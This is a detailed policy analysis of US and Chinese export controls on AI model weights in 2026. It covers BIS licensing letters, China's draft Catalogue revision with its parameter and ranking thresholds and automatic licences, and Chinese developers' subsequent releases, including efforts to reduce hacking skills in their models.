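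The case would then depend on the exclusion for published material. When the letter arrives, the weights are private, so they are subject to the EAR and BIS can attach a licence requirement to them. The government would argue that uploading them without a licence violates that requirement, even if they count as published afterwards. Section 734.7 slightly supports this reading, because it describes material as published when it "has been made available" to the public.

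The developer would answer that the regulation lists posting on a public website as a form of publishing, and that the official answer on journal papers exempts an export that itself makes technology public. BIS also wrote a special rule to treat posting encryption code as an export, which it would hardly have needed if uploading private software always counted as one. The developer seems to have the better argument. An is-informed letter can add a licence requirement only to items the regulations already cover.

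However, BIS could change that itself. It could send a letter to hold the weights back while it writes a third exception to the exclusion, after those for encryption and gun files. An interim rule can take effect the day BIS publishes it, as the one on chips did in November 2026. The developer could then raise a First Amendment claim, although Vagle notes that it is unclear whether weights are speech.

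The developer would probably not test the letter's legality by uploading the weights. Its executives could face prison under ECRA if its lawyers were wrong, while uploading would bring the release forward by only some months compared with winning in court first. A letter with a weak legal basis could therefore still delay an open model. Because such letters are private, a company might also cancel a release without the public learning why, and people could easily mistake the cancellation for a commercial decision.

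An open developer could not use the measures that offered Anthropic a way out of the dispute. Safeguards, customer monitoring and an initial list of approved partners would all be ineffective once the weights were public. Restricting downloads to approved people would mean checking every recipient's identity, which another essay in Just Security says would destroy "the core of open access". A negotiated settlement would therefore tend to produce either a later release, giving defenders time to repair software flaws the model can find, or a version with weaker hacking skills.

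### Khawam's chokepoints

Once the weights are public, a letter to the developer achieves almost nothing, because other people already have copies and the regulations no longer cover the files. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, by the lawyer Khawam (29 September 2026), accepts that developers lose control at this point but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. How useful such controls would be depends on which chokepoints a government can still control and what controlling each one would prevent.

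The most effective place to apply a control is the developer's own server, before the first upload. The June letter showed how quickly a control there can work, since it took two models offline within hours. But such a control limits only the abilities of that developer's models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that an export control works on something that "lives in one place", and that Mythos's skills were spreading. Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two attempts out of ten, compared with three for Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos. Foreigners could still use GPT-5.5 while Mythos was offline.

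Moonshot and Z.ai also published new open-weight models, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, within days of the letter. These releases are weaker evidence against the control. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model about six months older, so it was probably not a replacement for Mythos. A control on one company in June 2026 could have delayed access to the most advanced abilities by perhaps a few months for people who relied on open models, but only if other American companies with similar models also held back. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 suggests that the government was trying to persuade them to do so.

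Advanced chips are another chokepoint that remains after a model is published. Export controls on chips can make it harder for a foreign developer to train the next model, but they do much less to stop someone from using a model that is already public. A trillion 16-bit weights (two terabytes) would fit in the memory of 25 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Compressed to four bits per weight, they would fit in seven. Running the model takes some extra memory, but a foreign intelligence service could certainly get that many chips. A company serving millions of customers would need thousands, so chip controls limit commercial use of an open model much more than its use for espionage.

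BIS could still require a licence for some of the developer's later work, such as a better version kept private or unpublished technical help to a foreign customer. Under a separate power, it can also restrict Americans' support for foreign military intelligence, even when the item involved is outside the regulations. These controls would slow people who need continuing help from the developer, but a capable team could fine-tune the published weights by itself.

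Khawam's claim is therefore right about the period before publication and about the computing power needed to train or serve a model at scale. But controlling that computing power offers little protection against the misuse that worried the government in June, in which a small group uses a capable model to break into computers. To prevent that with an open model, officials would have to act before the weights are first uploaded.

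### US policy towards open weights since June

The White House had opposed such controls a year earlier. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, suggested that the United States should export open-weight models instead of restricting them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). The Anthropic letter led to no public restriction on American open weights, and the administration's next decision moved away from restriction.

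An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to set up a voluntary review of new frontier models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners who would get it early. In August, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) said that American open-weight models were reportedly exempt from the new guidelines. The White House then had no plans to publish the framework.

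This exemption is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the June letter. An open release can't be undone, so reviewing a model beforehand matters more for open weights than for closed ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* criticises the exemption and argues that reviewers also need the power to ban models that fail. Such a ban could work because the weights would still be private during the review. The article acknowledges the common view that nobody could enforce a ban on open weights, which is correct for weights already online.

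The administration may have thought the exemption would do little harm, since the leading American companies were not publishing their best models and Chinese laboratories were already giving away strong ones. That would be a good reason to let most American open models go without review, but not one with Mythos's abilities. The exemption also deprives BIS of the early notice it would need to send a letter in time, and developers still have no assurance that they won't receive one. Kessler told Congress in July that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models whose developers did not follow the review process. It is unclear whether he would use them against developers whom the reported exemption excuses from that process.

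Officials spent more of the summer on Chinese open models. Some proposed making companies liable for hosting them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned in a joint letter against broad restrictions on open models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the government to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. Listing would restrict what Americans could send to those companies, but would not in itself stop Americans from downloading the companies' published weights.

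By November the government had not acted against any Chinese AI company, and it was considering a milder measure. The Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to three people cited in a Reuters report carried by the Hindustan Times. It was not clear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. It would affect companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb said it used only a few Chinese models and ran them through American providers.

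Two Republican House committee chairmen were already investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They had written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a programming tool whose Composer 2 model builds on Moonshot's Kimi. One of the chairmen, John Moolenaar, welcomed the disclosure plan and argued that Chinese models carry risks even when American companies run them on their own machines. The government might also have had to disclose its own use, since one of its websites had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

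A disclosure rule would avoid the legal problems of a licence, because no one would have to decide whether weights are speech or whether access is an export. Officials could enforce it against companies they can easily find. It might lead some large American companies to switch to open models from Meta, Nvidia or the start-up Reflection AI. But it would do nothing about misuse, because hackers would not report which model they used. It would also give Chinese developers little reason to stop publishing, since they collect no fee when an American company runs a downloaded model on its own servers.

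## 2020 to October 2026: China's technology export rules reach AI models

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed requiring licences to export the country's most advanced AI models. American controls on model weights had so far covered only closed models. The Chinese draft would also cover open releases, because it treats publishing the weights of a listed model as an export. MOFCOM says it would license such releases almost automatically, so the effect on open releases will depend largely on how it interprets "automatic".

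### The Catalogue, from caffeine to TikTok

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology maintain the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Nobody may export prohibited technologies, and exporting restricted ones requires a licence. Exporters can export other technologies without a licence but must register the contracts.

China created the list when it joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 and had to open most of its trade. The list was originally for commercial technologies with no connection to security, according to *中国における「輸出禁止・輸出制限技術リスト」の施行について* (2023), a guide from CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information. It included methods of making caffeine and vitamin B2 until 2020, when the ministries removed them and narrowed an entry on silkworm breeding, according to the official record of the changes, *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》调整内容* (2020).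 CISTEC dates the turn towards security-related technology to the same revision.

One of the new restricted entries covered algorithms that use data about each user to choose what that user sees. In August 2020 the first Trump administration was threatening to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. Beijing added algorithms to the list after that threat, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A sale that included TikTok's recommendation algorithm now needed a licence, so MOFCOM could veto a deal already under negotiation, although the rule named no company.

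The next major revision cut the list from 164 entries to 134, according to *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun. 段, 鲁 and colleagues thought the changes would help internet and AI companies expand abroad. MOFCOM had published a draft in December 2022 and narrowed several of the draft's new entries after hearing from industry. In July 2025, MOFCOM added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries to the list.

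The Catalogue does not explain how officials decide on licences, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the 2025 edition (CSET, 2025). Separate regulations explain this, and their procedure assumes a sale. The exporter applies before serious negotiations begin, and officials have 30 working days to decide. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent, which allows the exporter to negotiate and sign a contract. The exporter then submits the contract, and officials have another 15 working days to check that it is genuine and grant the licence.

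An open release has no buyer or contract. So if MOFCOM listed AI models and changed nothing else, Chinese developers would face the same problem that American developers would face without the published exclusion.

### The meetings of summer 2026

In July 2026 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the discussions, reported that MOFCOM had led meetings with AI companies about limiting foreign access to their best models. The companies reportedly included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In the passages that Transpacifica quotes, two of those people said the participants had discussed limits on both closed and open models. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect.

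A few weeks later the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, published *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), which described an emerging policy with three tiers. Developers could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. The article appeared two months before the draft and is a useful baseline for comparison.

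MOFCOM has not confirmed the Reuters account. But it told journalists in October that officials had consulted the main companies before publishing the draft (the technology site IT之家, 2026, reproduced its answers in full). That fits the report of the summer meetings and makes it less likely that the draft surprised the leading laboratories.

### What Announcement 48 would control

The draft is part of Announcement 48, which MOFCOM issued with the Ministry of Science and Technology. The text published by 商务部 (2026) proposes 40 additions to the Catalogue, of which 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine. The ministries invited comments until 15 November. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, six of the AI entries would prohibit exports and 17 would restrict them.

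The prohibited AI entries are mostly about security. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), they include AI that writes malicious code or disguises it to avoid detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. High-performance agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software) are also prohibited if they serve such systems. The restricted entries are more varied and cover chip design, links between processors in clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, software that finds security flaws, and translation of China's minority languages.

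For open releases, the important restricted entry is the one on the "core technology" of large models. It covers a model's weights, its key checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), its source code and its architecture, along with methods for training it efficiently and running it fast. The entry applies if the model meets any one of these tests:

- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
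- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is among the global top ten, judged when the export takes place.

The compute test uses the same threshold as the American Framework. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no released Chinese model above it as of 20 October. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

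The test based on parameters already catches four models, by ChinaTalk's count: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. It suits Chinese models better than the compute threshold does because many of them use mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each token. The name of one Qwen model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. The usual estimate counts only the active parameters, so Alibaba would have to train such a model on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for V3. A model like this could therefore be very large and very good without coming near that threshold.

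The top-ten test is the loosest. ChinaTalk reports that the ranking could come from any mainstream Chinese or foreign evaluator or from a large industrial platform. It could measure overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide calls to the model, safety, training efficiency or something else. Evaluators rank models differently, and the draft does not specify whose ranking counts. If there are enough rankings, a large number of models could meet the test by appearing in the top ten of at least one.

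### Models trained on sensitive data

Other entries depend on what the developer trained the model on. Chinese law gives the strictest protection to "core data", which bears on national security and the foundations of the economy. "Important data" ranks below it and covers data whose leak might endanger national security, the running of the economy, social stability or public safety. For models that companies offer as a service, the draft would prohibit export if they were trained on core data and require a licence if they were trained on important data.

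These entries have no size threshold, so a small medical or mapping model could fall under them while a general chatbot many times larger would not. They apply even if the training data never leaves China, because the concern is what the model has learned from it.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal describes two exceptions to the important-data entry. The entry does not apply if anyone can lawfully obtain the data from public sources. It also does not apply if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the data the developer used, provided that the important data did not substantially improve core research capabilities in its field, that the developer took the necessary security measures, and that the model does not reproduce the important data in its answers. For a training set the size of V3's, the 0.1% limit would allow almost 15 billion tokens. The condition on reproducing data may be harder to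 meet, because it is difficult to prove that a model will never repeat something it was trained on.

A model that this entry doesn't cover can still be restricted because of its size or ranking. Some early reports combined these grounds into a single test. The Straits Times wrote that the restriction would cover models trained on important data that also had 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank, which would be a much narrower rule. Both law firms, whose accounts of the draft are more detailed, treat the grounds as separate.

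### What counts as an export

According to MOFCOM's answers, the main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. For a restricted model, the draft and the answers would lead to these results:

| What the developer does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an API, app or website | Outside the rules |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the rules |
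| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer to run | Ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence available |
| Passes on weights that are already public | Outside the rules |

This takes the opposite position on API access from the US government's June letter to Anthropic. It is easier to defend on the wording of an export rule, because the customer never receives the model. It also does not affect ordinary sales of AI services abroad.

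The rules are less clear about models on users' own devices. Jincheng Tongda & Neal notes that MOFCOM has not defined lightweight deployment and advises companies not to rely on the label alone. A compressed model on a laptop is still a file that the laptop's owner may be able to copy. If the exemption covered a fairly strong compressed version of a restricted model, a company could use an app to send abroad much of what it would otherwise need a licence to export.

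### Already public, newly published or prohibited

The draft treats past and future open releases differently. It excludes technology that has already entered the public domain, for example through open-sourcing or academic papers. According to Akin, this exclusion applies to every AI entry, including the prohibited ones. Nobody would need a licence to copy, host or modify weights that were already online.

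A new open release of a restricted model would be an export. MOFCOM lists open-sourcing among the activities that qualify for "automatic licences and other easing measures", along with building one's own data centres abroad, having chips made abroad, joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report from the Chinese business magazine Caixin, likewise says that past releases are outside the rules and future ones can get an automatic licence.

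The easing measures apply only to restricted technology, not to the prohibited entries. A company that had trained a model on core data therefore could not get an automatic licence to publish the weights, however small the model was.

The Chinese position is clearer than the American one on the first upload, whose status under the EAR is uncertain. The Chinese exclusion refers to technology that has already become public, and the draft deals with the act of open-sourcing separately, so the first upload of a restricted model needs a licence. The American rule is more generous to developers, but only because BIS has not amended it.

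### Kimi K3, DeepSeek and a small popular model

Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size test. Moonshot published its weights in the summer, and the Nanfengchuang magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) concludes that the new rules would place no real limit on the open version. But Moonshot would still need a licence to give a foreign partner unpublished material such as intermediate checkpoints and training code. It would also need an ordinary licence to sell the weights of an improved version privately to a bank in Singapore, but only an automatic licence to publish those weights.

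ERNIE 5.0 is a similar case, but Baidu has kept it closed, so the exclusion for public technology does not cover it. Baidu could keep selling access through an API, but it would need a licence to let a foreign company run ERNIE on that company's own machines.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the limit. 荣 places it in the global top ten, so it would still be restricted if DeepSeek had not already published the full weights under the permissive MIT licence. To publish a successor with 1.9 trillion parameters, DeepSeek would need an automatic licence if the model ranked in a top ten at the time, and no licence otherwise.

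Whether a model meets these tests could depend on when its weights are released. A model that nobody outside the company has used cannot appear in a public ranking, least of all one that counts calls. If DeepSeek posted the successor's weights on the day it announced the model, it could argue that the model met none of the tests at export. But if customers could use the model for some days before its weights came out, as Moonshot planned with Kimi K3, it might enter a top ten in that time and need a licence by the time its developer was ready to publish the weights. Officials could close this gap by relying on private tests or the developer's own benchmark results, but the draft does not say that they would.

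The usage test has its strangest effects on small models. A model with 30 billion parameters might be cheap, fast and far from the frontier, but popular enough with programmers to be among the ten most used on a platform. If its weights are already public, its popularity changes nothing. If its developer has offered it only through an API, the model is now restricted, although a better model with fewer users might not be. The developer could still publish it under an automatic licence, but would need an ordinary licence to install it for a customer in Jakarta.

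A rule like this would make more sense if MOFCOM wants to keep hold of commercially successful technology, which was the Catalogue's original purpose, than if it only wants to contain dangerous capabilities.

### Publishing early or staying small

ChinaTalk points out that the draft gives companies a reason to hurry. A developer with a nearly finished 3-trillion-parameter model could publish it before the final rules take effect. The weights would be in the public domain and would never need a licence. If automatic licences really are granted automatically, hurrying saves the developer only a little time and paperwork. Publishing early would mostly protect the developer if the final rules are stricter than the draft, but it would mean releasing the model before it is ready.

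A laboratory could also stay below 2 trillion parameters, and would lose very little by building a model with 1.95 trillion. But the gain is doubtful for a leading laboratory, since a model good enough to matter would probably enter a top ten soon after launch. The limit matters more to a company that sells weights privately to foreign customers and expects its model to do well without ranking near the top. Staying below it could spare the company from needing an ordinary licence for each sale.

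The limit will also become harder to avoid. ChinaTalk expects the next models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.ai to exceed it. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. MOFCOM has promised to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated, so it might raise the limit, but laboratories can't count on that when planning their next training runs.

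If these incentives work at all, they would at first lead to more open releases, or to slightly smaller models, rather than to fewer releases. A burst of releases in the months after October 2026 would be weak evidence that the draft was harmless, because developers might have rushed some of those models out to get ahead of it.

### How automatic is an automatic licence?

MOFCOM said that the easing measures would "basically" achieve its aim of 即报即出, which roughly means that an export can go ahead as soon as the exporter reports it. The ministry has not published a deadline, a list of grounds for refusal or a way to appeal.

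Under the draft, officials might still be able to refuse an "automatic licence" for open-sourcing. Chinese trade law has long used automatic licences to monitor certain goods that anyone may trade freely, and officials must grant them to anyone who applies properly. The draft would extend the term to technologies that the state restricts, so the same principle may not apply. If it did, the licence would be little more than a notification, like the one that the American rule of January 2000 required from people who published encryption code.

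*China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes in a table on the biomedical entries that "approval still applies" where the draft proposes automatic approval. This probably holds for the AI entries too, since they would use the same mechanism. Akin adds that MOFCOM has not released all the details of its easing measures.

Even without the power to refuse a release, officials could delay it by asking for more information or questioning whether it qualifies. A model is worth most in its first months, so a developer who had to wait ten weeks might sell access in the meantime and perhaps never publish. A Chinese developer is unlikely to get the fixed deadline and quick judicial review that *Freedman* requires in the United States, unless the final rules provide them.

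What counts as open-sourcing is also uncertain. Most Chinese developers publish weights but keep their training data and code private, and many engineers would not call that open source. MOFCOM presumably means the term to cover such releases, because Chinese companies mainly release open weights. Licences with conditions are harder to classify. Moonshot's licence for an earlier Kimi model required very large products to display the model's name, and other developers have excluded particular countries. The draft does not specify how many restrictions a release can carry and still count as open.

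The place of publication could matter too. Alibaba runs a model-sharing site, ModelScope, which foreigners can use. If a laboratory posted weights there first, on servers in China, it might claim that the model had entered the public domain before anything crossed the border. MOFCOM would probably reject this argument, since foreign downloads would follow within minutes, but nothing it has published so far rules the argument out.

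The prohibited entry on malicious code may be the most serious uncertainty for the strongest models. It seems aimed at specialised attack tools, but general models can also write malicious code. Kimi K3's results in the British and American hacking test suggest that open models already have some skill at attacking networks. If officials decided that a future general model met the entry's thresholds, its developer could not use the automatic licence. MOFCOM could block an open release this way without withdrawing its support for open source.

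### A duty to register, already in force

The licences are only a proposal, but Announcement 48 also created a duty to register exports, which took effect the same day and lasts until the revised Catalogue does. It applies to all 40 technologies, including those that the draft would prohibit. Before exporting one of them, a company has to register on MOFCOM's website if it is doing any of the following:

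- transferring ownership abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- licensing technology in China for use abroad;
- letting a foreign party become the owner or controller of the technology;
- anything else that MOFCOM specifies by notice.

Exports that had begun but were unfinished on 16 October also count. The third of these would cover deals like Meta's abandoned purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

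To register, a company reports the recipient, the country, the technology and its use, and the expected price. Registration is not a licence, and the announcement does not mention any need to wait for approval. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses that the draft's prohibitions do not apply yet, so a company may still be able to export something that the final Catalogue would ban, as long as it registers and no other law prohibits the export.

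Whether a developer has to register an open release is less certain. An open licence allows people everywhere to use the weights, which looks like licensing technology for use abroad. ChinaTalk also found that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which could be meant for open-sourcing. But the form also has questions about the recipient and price, and an open release has neither. A careful company would probably register anyway, because the form takes little effort to fill in and a dispute with the ministry could do serious harm.

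ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision in which MOFCOM demanded registration while its draft was still open for comment, and thinks Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license. If so, the exports that companies report this winter could affect the final thresholds.

No final Catalogue seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a law firm's commentary posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed, though the firm may have written it some weeks earlier. MOFCOM took almost a year to finish the 2023 revision and more than six months to finish the July 2025 one. At a similar pace, the AI entries would become final between the spring and autumn of 2027, and they might be narrower than the draft, as happened in 2023.

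### Protecting openness, or preparing to end it

MOFCOM presents the draft as good for open source. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes a spokesperson who said that most AI technology could still leave China freely and that the update was routine and aimed at no particular country. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who say much the same. Global Times is a state newspaper and could hardly contradict the government, so its article is evidence of the official line more than of the policy's effects.

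There are better reasons to think Beijing wants open releases to continue, at least for now. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help China make up for its shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a common model to design for. Stopping open releases would damage both interests. The draft is also milder than the tiers they described in August. They expected frontier models to go through a security review before release, while the draft offers such models a licence that is supposed to involve hardly any review. An official who wanted to stop open releases in 2026 could easily have listed the weights of large models and left out the special treatment for open-sourcing.

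荣 also suggests that Beijing is concerned about ownership and wants to stop companies from developing technology in China, moving abroad and selling themselves to a foreign buyer. This explanation fits the registration rules well, because three of the four situations that require registration involve a sale, a licence or a change of control. Publishing weights for everyone transfers no ownership and gives no single foreign company an advantage.

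Others see preparation for a harder policy. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, called the draft "more than routine maintenance" and noted that it concentrates on industries where China's advantage is growing. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary sympathetic to Beijing, welcomes the new list as bargaining leverage. It argues that China can now restrict technologies in which it leads, just as the United States can restrict chips and design software. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is leaving open models alone for now while showing that it could cut off the supply.

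The Catalogue's recent history supports them. ChinaTalk observes that in the last few years MOFCOM has used it mostly for technologies the rest of the world depends on, such as rare earth processing. But a factory that loses its supply of rare earth magnets soon has to stop work, while a company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can run it indefinitely. By restricting open releases, Beijing could withhold only future models. That would most hurt foreign users who need to stay close to the frontier, though less so if American or European developers published comparable models.

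The draft itself provides the strongest evidence for the second view. MOFCOM proposes to leave API access outside the rules, with no licence or report required. It could have done the same for new open releases of restricted models, which would have protected openness better. It chose to require a licence, so it at least wants to know about each release beforehand. Once companies are used to applying, MOFCOM could, without a new law, make the licence harder to get. If it dropped open-sourcing from the list of eased activities, developers would have to use the ordinary procedure, which no open release could satisfy because it requires a letter of intent, a negotiation and a contract with a foreign party.

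The draft protects open releases under present policy, but it also gives the government a convenient way to end them. Beijing may not have decided whether it will ever want to. The detailed rules on automatic licences should indicate its intentions better than MOFCOM's statements about open source, because officials who expected to refuse licences would have reason to avoid a short deadline and a duty to approve.

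## October to December 2026: what Chinese developers released after the draft

Most leading Chinese developers continued to publish weights after MOFCOM issued its draft on 16 October 2026. By 4 December, Alibaba was the only one known to have withheld a new flagship's weights outright, and it had already kept a top model closed that spring. There were bigger changes in how developers prepared models for release. Several removed hacking skills from their models, and DeepSeek announced conditions under which it might keep a future model closed.

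### Seven weeks of releases

DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash-1017 under the permissive MIT licence. The model's name suggests a date of 17 October, and it has 552 billion parameters, according to Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026). On 20 October, the company published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for customers, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026).

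On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the new interim rules. According to the technology site ITHome, both then completed open releases and licensing for use abroad. The account did not name the releases. DeepSeek may have registered the new model, although its 552 billion parameters would not be enough to put it on the draft's list, and it would have to qualify another way, such as by a top-ten rank. It may instead have registered DeepInfer, since the draft's entry on large models also covers methods for running them fast.

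Registration took the two companies six days at most. They also seem to have decided that an open release needs registering, though the announcement is unclear on this. A state broadcaster has an interest in showing that the rules work smoothly, so this is weak evidence of how they would apply to a more sensitive model.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, the date it had promised. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as "3T-class". K3.1 Pro is the only model in the record known to exceed the draft's limit of 2 trillion parameters. If the draft had been in force, Moonshot would have needed an automatic licence to publish the weights.

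Tencent and Baidu announced models in the same week that the Kimi weights came out. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg on 17 November that Alibaba had launched its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights, but they did not give the model's exact name or size.

| Release | Date | Weights | Parameters | Hacking skills reduced | Registration reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | About 17 October | Published | 552 billion | Not reported | Yes, for an unnamed release |
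| MiniMax, unnamed release | By 22 October | Open release reported | Unknown | Not reported | Yes |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | Published 4 November | 2.8 trillion | Yes | No |
| Tencent Hy4 | 4 November | Promised, with no date as of 8 November | 770 billion | Yes | No |
| Baidu ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | 5 November | Published | 280 billion | Not reported | No |
| Alibaba, newest flagship Qwen | By 17 November | Withheld | Unknown | Yes | No |

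Z.ai and Xiaomi do not seem to have launched new flagships in these weeks. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 in August, and Xiaomi had published MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September. Brand and Lambert found that MiMo-V2.6-Pro still led one ranking of open models on 20 October.

### How the record fits the four outcomes

No developer that was publishing its best model in early October is known to have kept its next one closed. Alibaba is the only developer that might be counted as having stopped, and it had stopped publishing its best model before the draft. Baidu also continued its existing practice of publishing smaller models while keeping its largest, ERNIE 5.0, closed.

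The evidence of delay is also weak. Moonshot published Kimi K2's weights on launch day in July 2025, but took 12 days to publish those of K3.1 Pro. It had already promised a similar gap of 11 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026, three months before the draft. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights, according to Ding and Anderson. That probably took some time, but Z.ai had finished by August, also before the draft. Hy4 is a better candidate for a delay caused by the draft, because Tencent announced it afterwards and set no date for the weights.

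No Chinese developer is known to have moved its releases abroad. Some strong open models came from developers outside China. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot's release, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, and the American start-up Reflection AI had published its 501-billion-parameter Beam by 20 October. Models of this size take months to train, so neither company could have built its model in response to the draft.

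That leaves weaker releases, and here the record has much more to offer.

### What Moonshot and Tencent removed

Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training text and from the tasks the model was rewarded for completing during reinforcement learning, but kept material on general programming. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to the Reuters report *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, published in The Indian Express.

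Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement since K3 on this test, and the released model is still far better at hacking than K3. No outsider had checked these figures at launch.

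DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which anyone could already download, solved 85.7% of the same test. The cuts made K3.1 Pro slightly worse at hacking than V4.1-Flash, when it would otherwise have been better. If the test is a fair measure, K3.1 Pro's weights gave attackers little that V4.1-Flash didn't already offer.

Someone could try to train the missing skills back in. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the model shares its base with K3. If so, the filtering affected only the later stages of training, and the base still contains whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Retraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters requires a lot of hardware, so the filtering does make this harder for small groups. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing such material was a good but imperfect compromise between cost and effectiveness.

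Tencent removed material that teaches network attacks from Hy4's training data. Its own security laboratories then tested the model and reported no prominent offensive risk. Hy4 scored 30.4 out of 100 on a test of designing biology experiments, well below the leading models. Without results for an unfiltered version, readers cannot tell how much ability the filtering removed and how much Hy4 would have lacked anyway.

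Ding and Anderson also list Alibaba among the developers that scaled down their models' offensive skills, even though Alibaba kept its flagship's weights private and could have relied on filters around the model.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

In early December DeepSeek published a policy covering four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. It assesses each model separately in each area and assigns one of three levels, which the Russian business site Inc. Russia describes:

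- **L1:** the model is weaker than the best open models in that area. DeepSeek can publish it after routine checks.
- **L2:** it matches or beats the best open models but trails the leading closed ones. DeepSeek requires a further risk assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee, and may publish in stages.
- **L3:** it matches or beats the leading closed models in at least one area. DeepSeek must show an adequate margin of safety before publishing. Otherwise it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit some abilities.

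DeepSeek decides on API access separately, so it could sell access to a model whose weights it withheld. Kommersant's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом* (2026) points out that the policy does not close any particular model.

Moonshot's figures would put K3.1 Pro at L2 for hacking without the cuts and at L1 with them. The two companies seem to judge a release in much the same way, by how far it would go beyond what people can already download.

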